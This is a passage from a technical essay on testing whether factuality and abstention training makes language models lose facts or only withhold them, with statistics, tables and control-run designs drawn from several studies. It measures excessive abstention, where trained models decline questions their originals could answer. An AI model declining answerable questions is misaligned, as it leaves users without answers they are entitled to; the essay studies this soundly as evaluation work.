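95% interval = 0.4 ± 1.96 × 1.41 = 0.4 ± 2.8, or −2.4 to +3.2 points

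The result is therefore consistent with a loss of up to 2.4 points, or 12% of the original score. If training had erased every right answer that disappeared in free mode, the forced score would have fallen by at most 2.2 points, which is inside the interval. Withholding is still the better explanation, but the flat forced score doesn't rule out that the model lost most of those facts.

The 10% is an assumption, based on the figure Kübler and colleagues give as typical for models that developers have compressed or otherwise altered to run more cheaply. Factuality training probably changes a model's answers more than those alterations do, which would raise the figure. But the models Kübler and colleagues tested got about half the questions right, and a model that scores 20% has fewer right answers to lose, which would lower it. The table shows how the interval depends on this figure, and what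 a test on the full set would have given with the same 0.4-point rise.

| Share of questions that changed sides | 95% interval with 500 questions (points) | 95% interval with about 14,000 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.6 to +2.4 | 0.0 to +0.8 |
| 10% | −2.4 to +3.2 | −0.1 to +0.9 |
| 20% | −3.5 to +4.3 | −0.3 to +1.1 |

If 5% of the questions were lost or gained, the interval would rule out a fall of 2.2 points. At 20%, it would include a loss of a sixth of the model's original score. At 10%, the conclusion depends on how large a fall we would tolerate, because the smallest fall the data can rule out at the usual one-sided 5% level is 1.645 × 1.41 − 0.4, or 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues could settle which percentage applies by publishing the counts of lost and gained questions. Running both models on all of PopQA would be better still, since it would shrink the margin of error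 to about half a point if 10% of the questions were lost or gained.

The GPQA scores are even less informative. With 20% of the 448 questions switching between right and wrong, the margin of error for the change in score is about 4.1 points, so neither the larger model's 0.6-point rise nor the smaller model's 1.6-point fall is distinguishable from chance.

### Lost and gained answers in a study of abstention

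*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) reports the counts missing from the PopQA result. Zhang first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer multiple-choice questions about images, then added abstention in several ways and compared each resulting model with the one that had only the answer training. The test had 5,626 answerable items.

| Step | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy (points) |
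|---|---|---|---|
| Answer training | 29 | 57 | +0.50 |
| Plain abstention training | 140 | 33 | −1.90 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA (abstention training with an added signal of how well image and text match) | 62 | 41 | −0.37 |
| ReFrain, set to lose no right answers | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| ReFrain, set to lose up to 0.5% | 8 | 0 | −0.14 |

For plain abstention training, the 95% interval is a fall of 1.01 to 2.84 points. CLIP-UP EmbLoRA lost 62 right answers but gained 41 others, so its net loss was only 21 answers, or 0.37 points.

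ReFrain, Zhang's own method, adds a small classifier without changing the trained model. The classifier estimates from the model's output whether any of the options answers the question. If the estimate falls below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the model's choice with "none of the above". Zhang chose the highest threshold that lost no right answers on a separate set of images.

On the main test, ReFrain kept every right answer, including all 57 gained from the answer training. It also kept every right answer on 912 new items. But when Zhang applied it to two models without the answer training, it lost two right answers on one and four on the other. On questions with no valid answer, ReFrain correctly abstained 61.9% of the time, compared with 87.5% after plain abstention training.

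#### What the accuracy measure counts

These losses don't show forgetting. Every answerable question offered "none of the above" alongside the correct option, and choosing "none of the above" counted as an error. This was free mode, since the model could abstain, and a right answer that it withheld counted as lost. The 140 losses after plain abstention training may include many withheld answers. ReFrain's eight losses must all be withheld answers, because the method can't alter the model's knowledge or switch its choice to another option. A forced version of the test would use the same questions without "none of the above".

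#### Questions that aren't independent

After answer training, the model got 57 questions right that it had previously missed, and missed 29 that it had previously got right. Zhang reports that the 95% interval for the net gain includes zero, although McNemar's test appears to give strong evidence of improvement. By that test, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.4% if gains and losses were equally likely.

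The discrepancy arises because the formulas above treat every question as separate evidence, but Zhang's test set contains many items about the same image, including the same question with its options reordered. The 57 gained items came from only 28 groups of related images.

Zhang allowed for this with a bootstrap, which draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference between the models. Zhang repeated the process 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For plain abstention training, the simple formula would have given an interval of −2.4 to −1.4 points, half as wide as Zhang's.

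PopQA can include several questions about one subject, so a tester should resample by subject rather than by question. The sample sizes in the table above would also need to be larger if many questions were related.

#### Which answers the model lost

Matched records also show which kinds of answers a model is most likely to lose. After plain abstention training, the model lost 34 of the 57 answers (60%) it had just gained in answer training, but only 106 of the 4,850 (2%) it had got right both before and after answer training. Some of that gap is probably regression to the mean, since a few of the 57 may have been lucky. Zhang also notes that the two groups differ in difficulty.

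All these figures come from one run of answer training. Zhang's intervals account for the choice of images but not for the chance that a second run, with a different random seed, would produce a model that kept different answers. The PopQA intervals likewise apply only to the model that Chen and colleagues tested. A claim about Binary RAR as a method would need several training runs.

### A reporting template

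The example below uses Model B, with one twentieth of its original score as the margin.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions and how the tester chose them | 1,000 from PopQA, at random, each about a different subject |
| Refusals left in forced mode | 3 before training and 7 after, counted as wrong |
| Forced accuracy | 20.0% before, 20.0% after |
| Right both times, lost, gained, wrong both times | 136, 64, 64, 736 |
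| Ordinary variation | 39 lost and 39 gained between two runs of the original model |
| Change, with 95% interval | 0.0 points (−2.2 to +2.2) |
| Margin, and when the tester fixed it | 1 point, before running either model |
| Number of training runs | 1 |
| Conclusion | The test can't rule out a loss of more than 1 point |

If the lower end of the interval had been above −1, the conclusion would have been that any loss is probably smaller than 1 point. If the whole interval had been below zero, the conclusion would have been that forced accuracy fell, even if the fall was within the 1-point margin.

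The tester should also publish a file with one row per question, giving a fixed question number, both models' answers and both grades. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept results for 5,000 items under each of two conditions but had no shared item numbers to link them, so it couldn't run McNemar's test, and it describes its claim of equivalence as only suggestive.

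## Examining the questions the model declined

A forced-answer score covers every question, including the many that the trained model would have answered anyway. The questions it declines provide most of the evidence about whether it has lost facts or is withholding them, so it helps to score those separately.

The tester runs the trained model in free mode, lists the questions it declines, and then has both models answer them in forced mode. The trained model will decline some borderline questions on one run but not the next, so it's safer to run free mode several times and list the questions it declines in most runs. The tester should settle the list before looking at any forced answers. Otherwise, lucky and unlucky answers could influence which questions are included, as can happen with a known set.

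### Four possible outcomes

Each declined question has one of four outcomes in forced mode.

| Original model | Trained model | What the outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Excessive abstention, because the model could still give the answer |
| Right | Wrong | Possible lost knowledge |
| Wrong | Wrong | Good abstention |
| Wrong | Right | Excessive abstention, on an answer that the model gained or guessed |

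If the original model was right and the trained model is wrong, abstaining is still the best thing the trained model can do for its user. A free-mode test would therefore count the abstention as a success, even though this is the outcome that points to forgetting. (One answer from each model isn't enough to classify a particular question, since answers also change between runs of the same model.)

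*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) uses a similar classification, called an abstention confusion matrix. It divides questions by whether the initial model got them right and by whether the trained model answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains. If the trained model abstains on a question that the initial model got right, its helpfulness score falls. An and Xu intend this score to penalize both unnecessary abstention and forgetting, but the matrix doesn't separate the two without a forced answer.

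An and Xu's training method could give testers an answer to grade for every question the model declined. The model first writes an answer and then adds "sure" or "unsure", and An and Xu treat "unsure" as an abstention. The training also rewards a correct answer whether or not the model is sure of it, which gives the model some incentive to guess well that Binary RAR does not provide.

### What the Binary RAR totals imply

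Chen and colleagues don't report forced accuracy on the declined questions alone, but we can estimate it from the totals. If the trained Qwen3-8B gave the same answers in both modes to the questions it attempted, any extra right answers in forced mode must have come from the declined questions:

PopQA: (20.6 − 18.0)/55.2 = 4.7%

GPQA: (48.8 − 44.2)/27.5 = 16.7%

On a PopQA sample of 500 questions, that would be 13 right answers out of 276 declined questions. This fits Chen and colleagues' description of a model that mostly declines questions it would otherwise get wrong, but the count doesn't show whether the original model would have answered more of those 276 questions correctly.

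The original model got 101 of the 500 questions right in forced mode, but we don't know how many of those were among the 276. Here are two invented patterns that both match the published totals.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, both models right | 9 | 8 |
| Declined, only the original right | 2 | 23 |
| Declined, only the trained model right | 4 | 5 |
| Declined, both models wrong | 261 | 240 |
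| Attempted, original right | 90 | 70 |
| Attempted, trained model right | 90 | 90 |
| Total right, original and trained | 101 and 103 | 101 and 103 |

In pattern A, the model has lost almost nothing. In pattern B, it now misses 23 of the 31 declined questions that the original got right, but gains on the questions it still attempts make up for the loss. Pattern B seems less likely, because the training gave the model little chance to learn new facts. But the totals can't rule it out. Anyone with both models' answers to each question could find out which pattern occurred by counting.

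#### Why the GPQA figure is below chance

The estimate of 16.7% is below the 25% that blind guessing would give. Out of 123 questions, that is equivalent to about 21 right answers instead of about 31.

Tempting wrong options could explain the gap. If so, the original model should also do badly on these questions. The same arithmetic puts its accuracy on them at about 14.5%, which fits this explanation, but the estimate holds only if both models were right equally often on the questions that the trained model attempted.

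The trained model may also have kept refusing some of the declined questions in forced mode. Chen and colleagues graded GPQA by exact matching in free mode, and if they did the same in forced mode, a refusal or a badly formatted answer would have counted as wrong. A model that refused a third of the declined questions and guessed blindly on the rest would then get 16.7% right.

Some answers to the attempted questions may also have changed in forced mode. The original model scored 0.6 points lower on GPQA in forced mode than in free mode, although guessing on the 1.2% of questions it had declined should have raised its score by about 0.3 points. The forced prompt therefore seems to have lowered its score by about 0.9 points. If the prompt lowered the trained model's score by the same amount, that model's accuracy on the declined questions would be about 20%.

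Finally, the gap could be noise. Only 21 right answers from 123 blind guesses would be fairly surprising, since the standard error is about 5. But the 21 is an estimate that comes from subtracting two totals, so it also includes any changes on the other 325 questions. If a tenth of those switched between right and wrong, the standard error would be about 7.5, and a shortfall of ten would not be surprising.

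### Two studies of declined questions

Park and colleagues measured forced accuracy on declined questions directly, by making their document-reading models answer the questions they had declined.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B attempted (%) | Qwen2.5-7B declined (%) | Qwen3-8B attempted (%) | Qwen3-8B declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 50.53 | 14.42 | 55.11 | 12.90 |
| TriviaQA | 67.77 | 13.81 | 72.00 | 11.22 |
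| MuSiQue | 26.47 | 4.90 | 27.86 | 4.51 |
| Average of seven sets | 47.72 | 12.89 | 53.84 | 10.94 |

The Qwen3-8B model was about five times as accurate on the questions it chose to answer as on those it declined, which is strong evidence that it abstained on the right questions. Park and colleagues used exact matching, which may have rejected some correct but awkwardly worded forced answers, but that is unlikely to explain the 43-point gap.

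The number of right answers withheld also depends on how often a model declines. With abstention disabled, Park and colleagues' Qwen3-8B model got 47.9% of all PopQA questions right. Together with the figures in the table, this suggests that it would have declined about 17% of the questions and withheld right answers to about 2.2%. Binary RAR's estimated accuracy on declined questions was much lower, at 4.7%, but it declined over half of PopQA, so it withheld right answers to 2.6% of all questions.

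Park and colleagues don't report how the original model did on the declined questions, so we can't tell from their figures whether the model got more of them right before training. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) report the original model's results on declined questions, but not the trained models' forced answers.

DeclineCraft has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to the unanswerable ones appear only on wiki pages newer than the documents the models could search. Thakur and colleagues compared two Trust-Align models with the Qwen2.5 models they were built from. Other researchers had trained the Trust-Align models to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain otherwise. Three judge models scored the answers and gave half credit for partly correct ones.

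| | Trust-Align 3B | Trust-Align 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions declined, out of 700 | 395 | 401 |
| Original model's score on declined questions (%) | 43.2 | 52.4 |
| Original model's score on all answerable questions (%) | 49.1 | 57.9 |
| Original model's score on attempted questions, by subtraction (%) | 56.7 | 65.3 |
| Trained model's score on attempted questions (%) | 52.2 | 57.4 |

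The original models did only slightly worse on the questions the trained models declined than on the whole set. So the trained models declined many questions that the original models could answer, and chose which to decline little better than at random. But without forced answers, we can't tell whether the trained models could still have answered those questions.

The last two rows suggest a different loss, in accuracy on the questions the trained models still answer. Thakur and colleagues describe the trained models as about as accurate as their originals on attempted questions, but they score the originals on the larger set of questions that those models attempted. On the questions that the trained models attempted, the originals scored about 4.5 and 8 points higher. Training may have changed how the models read documents or how fully they answered, so this isn't clear evidence of lost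 facts. It does show why a tester shouldn't examine only the declined questions.

The models in both studies had documents to consult, so neither study tests pure recall. On DeclineCraft, documents raised the average score from 24.3% to 68.5% across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. A model that declines a DeclineCraft question may have failed to find the answer in a passage rather than failed to recall it from its parameters.

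Thakur and colleagues also show that the list of declined questions can depend heavily on the prompt. They tested a third model, Abstain-R1 3B, with the prompt used in its training. The model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, correctly abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions with the standard prompt and on 75.7% with the Abstain-R1 prompt. The trained model reached 87.7%, so most of the apparent effect of training came from the prompt. Readers therefore need the free-mode prompt to interpret a list of declined questions.

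### Questions that people skip

In Koriat and Goldsmith's second memory experiment, people were right on only about 8% of the ordinary questions they had skipped, though nothing had happened to make them forget. Anyone who skips mostly questions they would get wrong will have low accuracy on them. So a trained model that gets only 5% or 10% of its declined questions right may not have forgotten anything. To tell whether it has lost facts, a tester has to know how often the original model got the same questions right.

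That comparison needs a large set of questions, because the original model will have gotten most of the declined questions wrong too. In pattern A, it got only 11 of the 276 right, so at most 11 could show a loss. At the same rate, the full PopQA set would provide about 300 such questions. The tester can then make a known set from the declined questions and run the original model on it again for a new baseline. If the original model scores 80% on that run and the trained model scores 75%, the trained model is withholding most of the answers. If the trained model scores 15%, it has lost most of them or can no longer produce them on request.

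### The Refusal Index

Forced accuracy on declined questions is hard to compare between models because it depends on how many questions each model declines. A model that declines only a few can limit them to those it is least likely to get right, but one that declines most of the test will include many it could answer.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure meant to avoid this problem. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of declining and its probability of answering wrongly. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline harder questions, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

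Measuring those probabilities directly would require asking each question many times, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes. The model may decline questions in the first pass but must answer them in the second. The researchers then classify each question by whether the model initially declined it and whether its answer was correct.

Their statistical model gives every question two hidden scores, one for how inclined the model is to decline it and one for how likely the model is to get it wrong. The scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. The model declines when the first score is above one threshold and answers wrongly when the second is above another. The overall shares of declined and wrong questions determine the thresholds, and ρ is the value that best matches the overlap. The index is then

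Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose a model declines 500 of 1,000 questions, and would get 500 of the 1,000 wrong if it answered them all. When forced, it gets 350 of the declined questions wrong and 150 right. With both shares at exactly one half, the overlap has a simple formula:

share declined and wrong = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

The overlap here is 0.35, so ρ is about 0.59 and the index is about 0.57. If the model had declined questions at random, about 250 of its answers to the declined questions would have been wrong and the index would have been 0.

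Here is what the same model would do with more or less caution if its forced accuracy stayed at 50% and its index at 0.57.

| Questions declined (%) | Right on declined questions, when forced (%) | Right on attempted questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 58 |
| 50 | 30 | 70 |
| 80 | 42 | 83 |

Accuracy on the declined questions rises from 17% to 42%, although the model's total knowledge and its ability to rank questions by difficulty do not change.

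Pan and colleagues tested the index on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of abstention. For five models, its standard deviation across the prompts averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% to 47% for five simpler measures. It was less stable for Gemma-3-12B, at 23%. Across models, the index also agreed closely with a measure that samples each question 100 times. Pan and colleagues note that the index needs more questions than plain accuracy does, and a model that reliably follows instructions to answer or decline.

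The Binary RAR totals imply an index of about 0.7 on PopQA and 0.6 on GPQA, again assuming that attempted answers didn't change. On PreciseWikiQA, a set of questions generated from Wikipedia, Pan and colleagues report 0.36 to 0.54 for five open models. The question sets differ and the PopQA estimate depends on only 13 right answers, but the comparison somewhat supports Chen and colleagues' claim that the trained model is good at recognizing what it can answer.

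Forgetting can raise the index, so a high index doesn't show that a model has kept its facts. Suppose the model in the example forgets 50 of the 150 answers it was withholding and still declines those questions. It now gets 400 of its 500 declined questions wrong in the second pass, and its index rises from 0.57 to about 0.7. Refusals in the second pass can also raise the index, because Pan and colleagues count them as wrong answers. They say that most models rarely refuse under their second-pass prompt, but a model trained heavily to abstain might refuse more often.

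For a retention test, the second pass needs an extra step, in which the original model answers the same declined questions.

### When only three shares are available

A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, may give only the shares of questions that the model got right, got wrong and declined. These shares show how often the model makes errors and how accurate it is when it answers. Pan and colleagues point out that a single score combining the shares doesn't measure how well the model chooses which questions to decline, since prompting the model to be more cautious can by itself change the score.

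The shares say even less about forgetting. If answers to attempted questions stay the same in forced mode, the new model's forced accuracy can't be higher than 1 minus its wrong share, and the old model's can't be lower than its right share. So the shares prove a fall only when

new wrong share > old wrong share + old declined share

If training reduces the share of wrong answers, as factuality training is supposed to do, a reader can't prove from the shares of right, wrong and declined answers alone that the model lost facts, however many it lost. The reader can prove that forced accuracy didn't fall, but only if the share of right answers after training is at least as large as the shares of right and declined answers before training combined.

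Assuming a value for the Refusal Index gives a better estimate of a single model's forced accuracy. Based on the shares alone, Claude Opus 4's forced accuracy on SimpleQA Verified could be anywhere from 19.2% to 83.7%. Under Pan and colleagues' statistical model, it would be about 34% if the index were 0.48, the average for the five open models on PreciseWikiQA, and about 26% if the index were 0.68.

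That range is much narrower than the original but still far too wide to detect a loss of a few points. It also depends on assuming a value for the index, which training may have changed. Instead of relying on that assumption, developers could have both the old and new models answer the questions that the new one declined, and publish the four counts.

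## Control runs that show what a level score means

A model's forced accuracy depends on how many facts its parameters hold and how reliably it produces them. Factuality training may erase some facts and at the same time improve elicitation, which means getting a model to express what its parameters already hold.

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions right in forced mode. Training erases 30 of the facts behind those answers, which alone would lower the score by 3 points. Training also makes the model better at producing facts that it knew but rarely stated, so it now correctly answers 30 questions it used to miss. The score stays at 20% even though training erased 15% of the facts behind the original correct answers.

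A question-by-question comparison would probably reveal this, because the model would lose about 30 more right answers than ordinary variation explains. But a loss and a gain can also affect the same question. Suppose training weakens a fact enough to cut the chance of a right answer from 70% to 54%, and better elicitation brings it back to 70%. The answers then look the same as before. Without the damage, better elicitation would have raised the chance to about 82%, but a tester can only learn that from a control run, which repeats the training with one thing changed.

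### What TruthRL changes besides abstention

Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a simpler approach, in which the starting model answers every question and a separate confidence estimator withholds the doubtful answers. They tested three models on three question sets (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA) without giving the models any documents. In each case they set the estimator's threshold so that both approaches answered the same number of questions.

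They then sorted the questions by whether the starting model was right or wrong, and by whether the final reply was right, wrong or an abstention. A method can reduce errors by correcting wrong answers or by withholding them:

errors after = errors before − (wrong to right − right to wrong) − wrong to declined

Dividing by the number of questions answered gives the error rate among the answers. If c is coverage and r₀ is the share of all questions that the starting model got wrong, then

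error rate = r₀/c − α − δ(1 − c)/c

Here α, which Zhang and colleagues call answering ability, is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, δ, is the share of declined questions that the starting model had got wrong.

| Method | Answering ability α (%) | Distinguishing ability δ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 5.07 | 84.29 |
| Starting model, withholding answers whose words it found improbable | 0.00 | 59.47 |
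| Starting model, asked whether its own answer is true | 0.04 | 74.84 |
| Starting model, withholding answers that vary in meaning over ten samples | 0.03 | 84.64 |

These are averages over the nine combinations of model and question set. The last method, semantic entropy, was as good as TruthRL at choosing which questions to decline. TruthRL still made fewer errors, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that its remaining advantage comes from answering better. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, 16.2% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 22.1% for the starting model with semantic entropy. Answering ability accounts for the whole difference, because TruthRL's distinguishing ability was slightly lower.

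The same result shows how much forgetting a forced-answer test could miss. The TruthRL model answered 72.7% of the TriviaQA questions, and its α of 6.13% amounts to a net gain of 4.5 right answers per 100 questions in the full set. It declined the other 27.3%, and the starting model had been right on 13.8% of those, or 3.8 per 100 in the full set. If training had erased all of those answers, forced accuracy would still have risen by about 0.7 points, provided the attempted answers stayed the same in forced mode.

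Over the nine combinations, the gain on attempted questions ranged from 0.2 to 5.1 points. It was 0.2 points for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, where the model also declined questions it had earlier answered correctly, worth 8.8 points. With so small a gain, a forced-answer test would have exposed nearly any loss among those declined questions.

Because α is a net figure, it can also hide losses among the questions the model still answers. Better formatting doesn't explain the gain, since Zhang and colleagues excluded questions on which any method produced an invalid reply. A change in grading also seems unlikely to explain it, because in a check against human graders, their judge wrongly rejected about as many answers from the TruthRL models as from the starting ones. But all the models reasoned before answering, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning rather than better recall.

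#### Training for accuracy alone

Zhang and colleagues next trained the same starting models with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by 2.4 to 5.9 points. The prompt asked for an answer and offered no way to abstain, so this is close to a gain in forced accuracy. Adding a confidence estimator to these models gave a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. Across all 27, the error rate was 1.5 points lower on average.

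Forced accuracy alone is a poor measure of retention. When training rewards right answers to factual questions, a model that forgets nothing should probably improve by a few points. A level score may mean that the model learned little about producing answers, or that it did learn but forgot enough facts to cancel the gain.

Wei and colleagues also ran both kinds of training. The table gives averages over four question sets, with no documents provided. The last two columns show how many of its declined questions the TruthRL model would have to answer correctly in forced mode to match each of the other models.

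| Starting model | Right before training (%) | Right after accuracy-only training (%) | Right after TruthRL (%) | Needed to match the starting model (%) | Needed to match accuracy-only training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 | 28.6 | 18.6 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 36.7 | 31.0 | 2.3 | 11.8 |

The accuracy-only models almost never abstained, so their scores are close to what they would get if forced to answer. The starting models declined about 15% of the questions and would probably have scored a little higher if forced to answer. Even so, the starting model's score is much easier to match than the accuracy-only model's. If the TruthRL version of Llama got 3% of its declined questions right, its forced accuracy would look level with the starting model's, but it would be more than 4 points below that of the accuracy-only model, which was trained with the same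 algorithm and a different reward.

### Drawing out facts that a model rarely states

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) told three models to answer with a single name or phrase, without any reasoning, and rewarded only right answers. They also removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question.

| Model | PopQA, before and after (%) | Natural Questions, before and after (%) | SimpleQA, before and after (%) |
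|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5, 31.4 | 30.2, 46.4 | 5.4, 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 21.1, 27.5 | 22.8, 36.9 | 3.6, 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.0, 22.3 | 21.4, 34.1 | 4.2, 3.9 |

Yang and colleagues argue that the training mostly makes existing facts easier to recall rather than adding new ones. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each Natural Questions item. Among questions where the model's most probable answer was initially wrong, training corrected about 52% when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, about 84% when it had appeared in at least 65, and only 6% to 13% when it had never appeared. Given 256 attempts at each question, the original model found nearly as many right answers as the trained one.

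This is good evidence that elicitation can raise a forced score substantially, but the gains in recall may be smaller than they look. On PopQA, ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.1 points, almost as much as the 5.3 from reinforcement learning. The training and test questions shared PopQA's 16 relations, so a model could learn which occupations or genres are common answers and guess better.

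The grading may also have inflated the gains. In a sample of 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, the judge accepted 45 and 59, a rise of 14 points. Human graders accepted 56 and 64, a rise of 8. The judge never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected fewer right ones after training. The sample is small, but such a shift in grading could easily hide a loss of a few points.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, used different relations for training and testing. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on PopQA facts that it couldn't state and that seemed to be absent from web text. They then tested it on facts that were common in web text but that it had missed three times out of three. Accuracy on these rose from 0% to 10.1%. Some of the rise was likely luck, because they had selected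 questions that the model missed. But a control run with supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached only 0.96%, so luck can't explain much of the 10.1%.

A better prompt can also draw out more of what a model knows. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with no further training, to recall related people, places and facts before answering, and its PopQA accuracy rose from 20.5% to 26.2%. Park and colleagues saw no benefit from step-by-step reasoning on PopQA with the same model, so the wording of the prompt seems to matter. A model with that much unstated knowledge could forget 3 points' worth of facts and still get the same score by stating more of what it still knows.

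It is uncertain whether this happened with Binary RAR. The method rewards right answers more than wrong ones but not more than abstentions, and its training prompts were ordinary conversations rather than short factual questions. None of the five methods that Chen and colleagues compared raised forced accuracy on PopQA by more than 0.4 points. That suggests any gain in elicitation was small, but none of the five was accuracy-only training.

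### Better formatting and better test-taking

Ma and Hewitt (2026) show in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that much of an apparent gain can come from the form of the answer. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA with a reward that gave full credit for an exact match and half credit for a longer reply containing the answer. Exact-match accuracy rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. When another model first extracted the answer from each reply, accuracy rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%, so about 17 of the 27 points came from answering in the expected form. A formatting gain of that size could hide a very large loss of facts from a tester who graded by exact match.

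On GPQA, better reasoning or test-taking can also hide lost facts. In the Binary RAR comparison, training for general quality raised Qwen3-8B's forced score from 48.2% to 52.2%, so a level GPQA score after factuality training could hide a loss of about 4 points.

Better reasoning doesn't explain the 4-point rise on GPQA very convincingly, however. The same model got worse on two sets of mathematics problems, from 92.8% to 88.1% on GSM8K and from 80.7% to 77.7% on Minerva, and gained only 0.7 points on a broader reasoning test. The smaller Qwen3-4B's GPQA score fell slightly with the same reward, and 4 points is close to the margin of error if a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong. The rise may be partly chance, and if so, one control run is not enough.

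### The control runs

| Control | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The same training with an accuracy-only reward | How far the same questions and algorithm raise forced accuracy when abstaining earns nothing |
| The same number of steps on unrelated data | The effect of further training of any kind |
| A run known to cause forgetting | Whether the test can detect a loss of the size that matters |
| Several checkpoints | Whether the score stayed level throughout or rose and fell back |
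| Several seeds | How much the score varies between runs of the same training |
| Test questions kept out of checkpoint selection | Whether the tester chose a checkpoint that happened to score well |

#### An accuracy-only reward

For TruthRL, this control changes only the reward for abstaining, from 0 to −1. It has to be the full −1 because Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question at −1, but coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9. For Binary RAR, the verifier would give 0 to any reply that declines to answer. The questions, number of steps and penalty for drifting from the original model should stay the same.

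If the factuality-trained model ends 3 points below the accuracy-only one, it may have lost facts, but it is also quite likely that it had less practice at producing them. Yang and colleagues found that training only on questions the model had missed in all 128 samples recovered 83% of the full gain, while training on those it usually got right recovered 31%. A model rewarded for abstaining will tend to decline those hard questions, so it gets less practice on them. The gap is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on the hidden loss than as an estimate of it, and the limit holds only if the accuracy-only run lost no facts. Testing the accuracy-only model on the known set gives some idea of whether it did.

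#### Unrelated data

A tester might train the original model on arithmetic, using the same algorithm, penalty and number of steps. If its forced accuracy on facts changes as much as the factuality-trained model's, the factuality reward isn't needed to explain the change. The training on general quality is a partial substitute for this control, because it used the same prompts with a different reward.

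#### A run known to cause forgetting

A level score is weak evidence that a model has kept its knowledge if the test has never detected a loss. The tester therefore needs to try the test on a model that has forgotten facts. Heavy fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause forgetting, but Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate losses in widely used kinds of training, so the tester can't assume that any particular run caused much forgetting.

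Planting a loss of known size is more reliable. For example, the tester could fine-tune a copy of the original model to give wrong answers to 30 of the 1,000 test questions, confirm that it misses them in several wordings, and then give the copy the same factuality training. If the test works, the copy should score about 3 points below the model that had only the factuality training. A smaller gap could mean that the factuality training restored some of the answers, which the tester can check by looking at the copy's answers to those 30 questions.

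If 10% of answers differ between the two models, a one-sided test would detect a 3-point loss about 91% of the time with 1,000 questions, but only about 69% with 500.

#### Checkpoints and seeds

A model's score might rise from 20% to 23% early in training, as elicitation improves, and then return to 20% as the model loses facts. The first and last scores would be the same, but scores from checkpoints in between would show that the model had improved and then lost the gain. Saving and testing five or six checkpoints takes far less compute than another training run.

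Training with separate seeds shows whether the method gives the same result each time. Suppose scores from repeated runs of the same training have a standard deviation of 1 point. With three factuality runs and three accuracy-only runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is about 2.3 points. Five of each would reduce it to about 1.5. Testing more questions reduces only the part of the variation between runs that comes from the choice of questions.

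#### Questions for the final test only

Chen and colleagues used forced scores in their early-stopping rule, which makes those scores weaker evidence of retention. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by always testing the last checkpoint. They also kept 256 PopQA questions for validation, separate from the 5,000 used in training and the 9,011 in the final test.

### What each pattern of results permits

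| Forced accuracy after factuality training | Result of the controls | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The accuracy-only run is level, and the test detects a planted loss | Any loss is probably smaller than the margin |
| Level | The accuracy-only run is 3 points higher | The model gives as many right answers as before, but may have lost up to about 3 points of facts |
| Level | The test misses a planted loss | None, because the test isn't sensitive enough |
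| Level on the random set | The known set falls below its new baseline | The model lost some answers and gained others |
| Level at the last checkpoint | Earlier checkpoints scored higher | Later training undid a gain, and more training might lower the score further |
| Higher | The accuracy-only run is equally high | There is no sign that rewarding abstention cost the model any facts |
| Lower | The run on unrelated data is equally low | Further training of any kind could explain the fall |
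| Lower | The run on unrelated data is level | Factuality training probably lowered the score, by erasing facts or putting them out of reach |
| Level in one run | Other seeds differ by more than the margin | The result applies to that model and not to the method |

"Level" here means that the whole confidence interval lies within a margin chosen in advance. All the comparisons assume the same forced prompt and grader, because neither an accuracy-only run nor a planted loss can correct for a grader that treats the models differently.

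### The cheapest adequate set

A tester with a small budget can start with two runs that need no training. The first repeats the original model on the known set, and the second adds a prompt that asks the model to recall related facts. If the prompt adds 5 points, the model has plenty of room for a hidden gain. Some room may remain even if the prompt adds nothing, because training can draw out answers that a prompt doesn't.

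The accuracy-only control is the only full training run essential for interpreting a level score. It should be practical for a small model. Yang and colleagues report about 80 hours of training for their experiments, on a single machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Planting a loss takes only a short fine-tuning run, but repeating the factuality training on the damaged copy takes as much computing as the original training. Without that repeat, the control can still check whether the forced-answer test finds the planted loss in the damaged copy, but not whether factuality training would have masked the loss.

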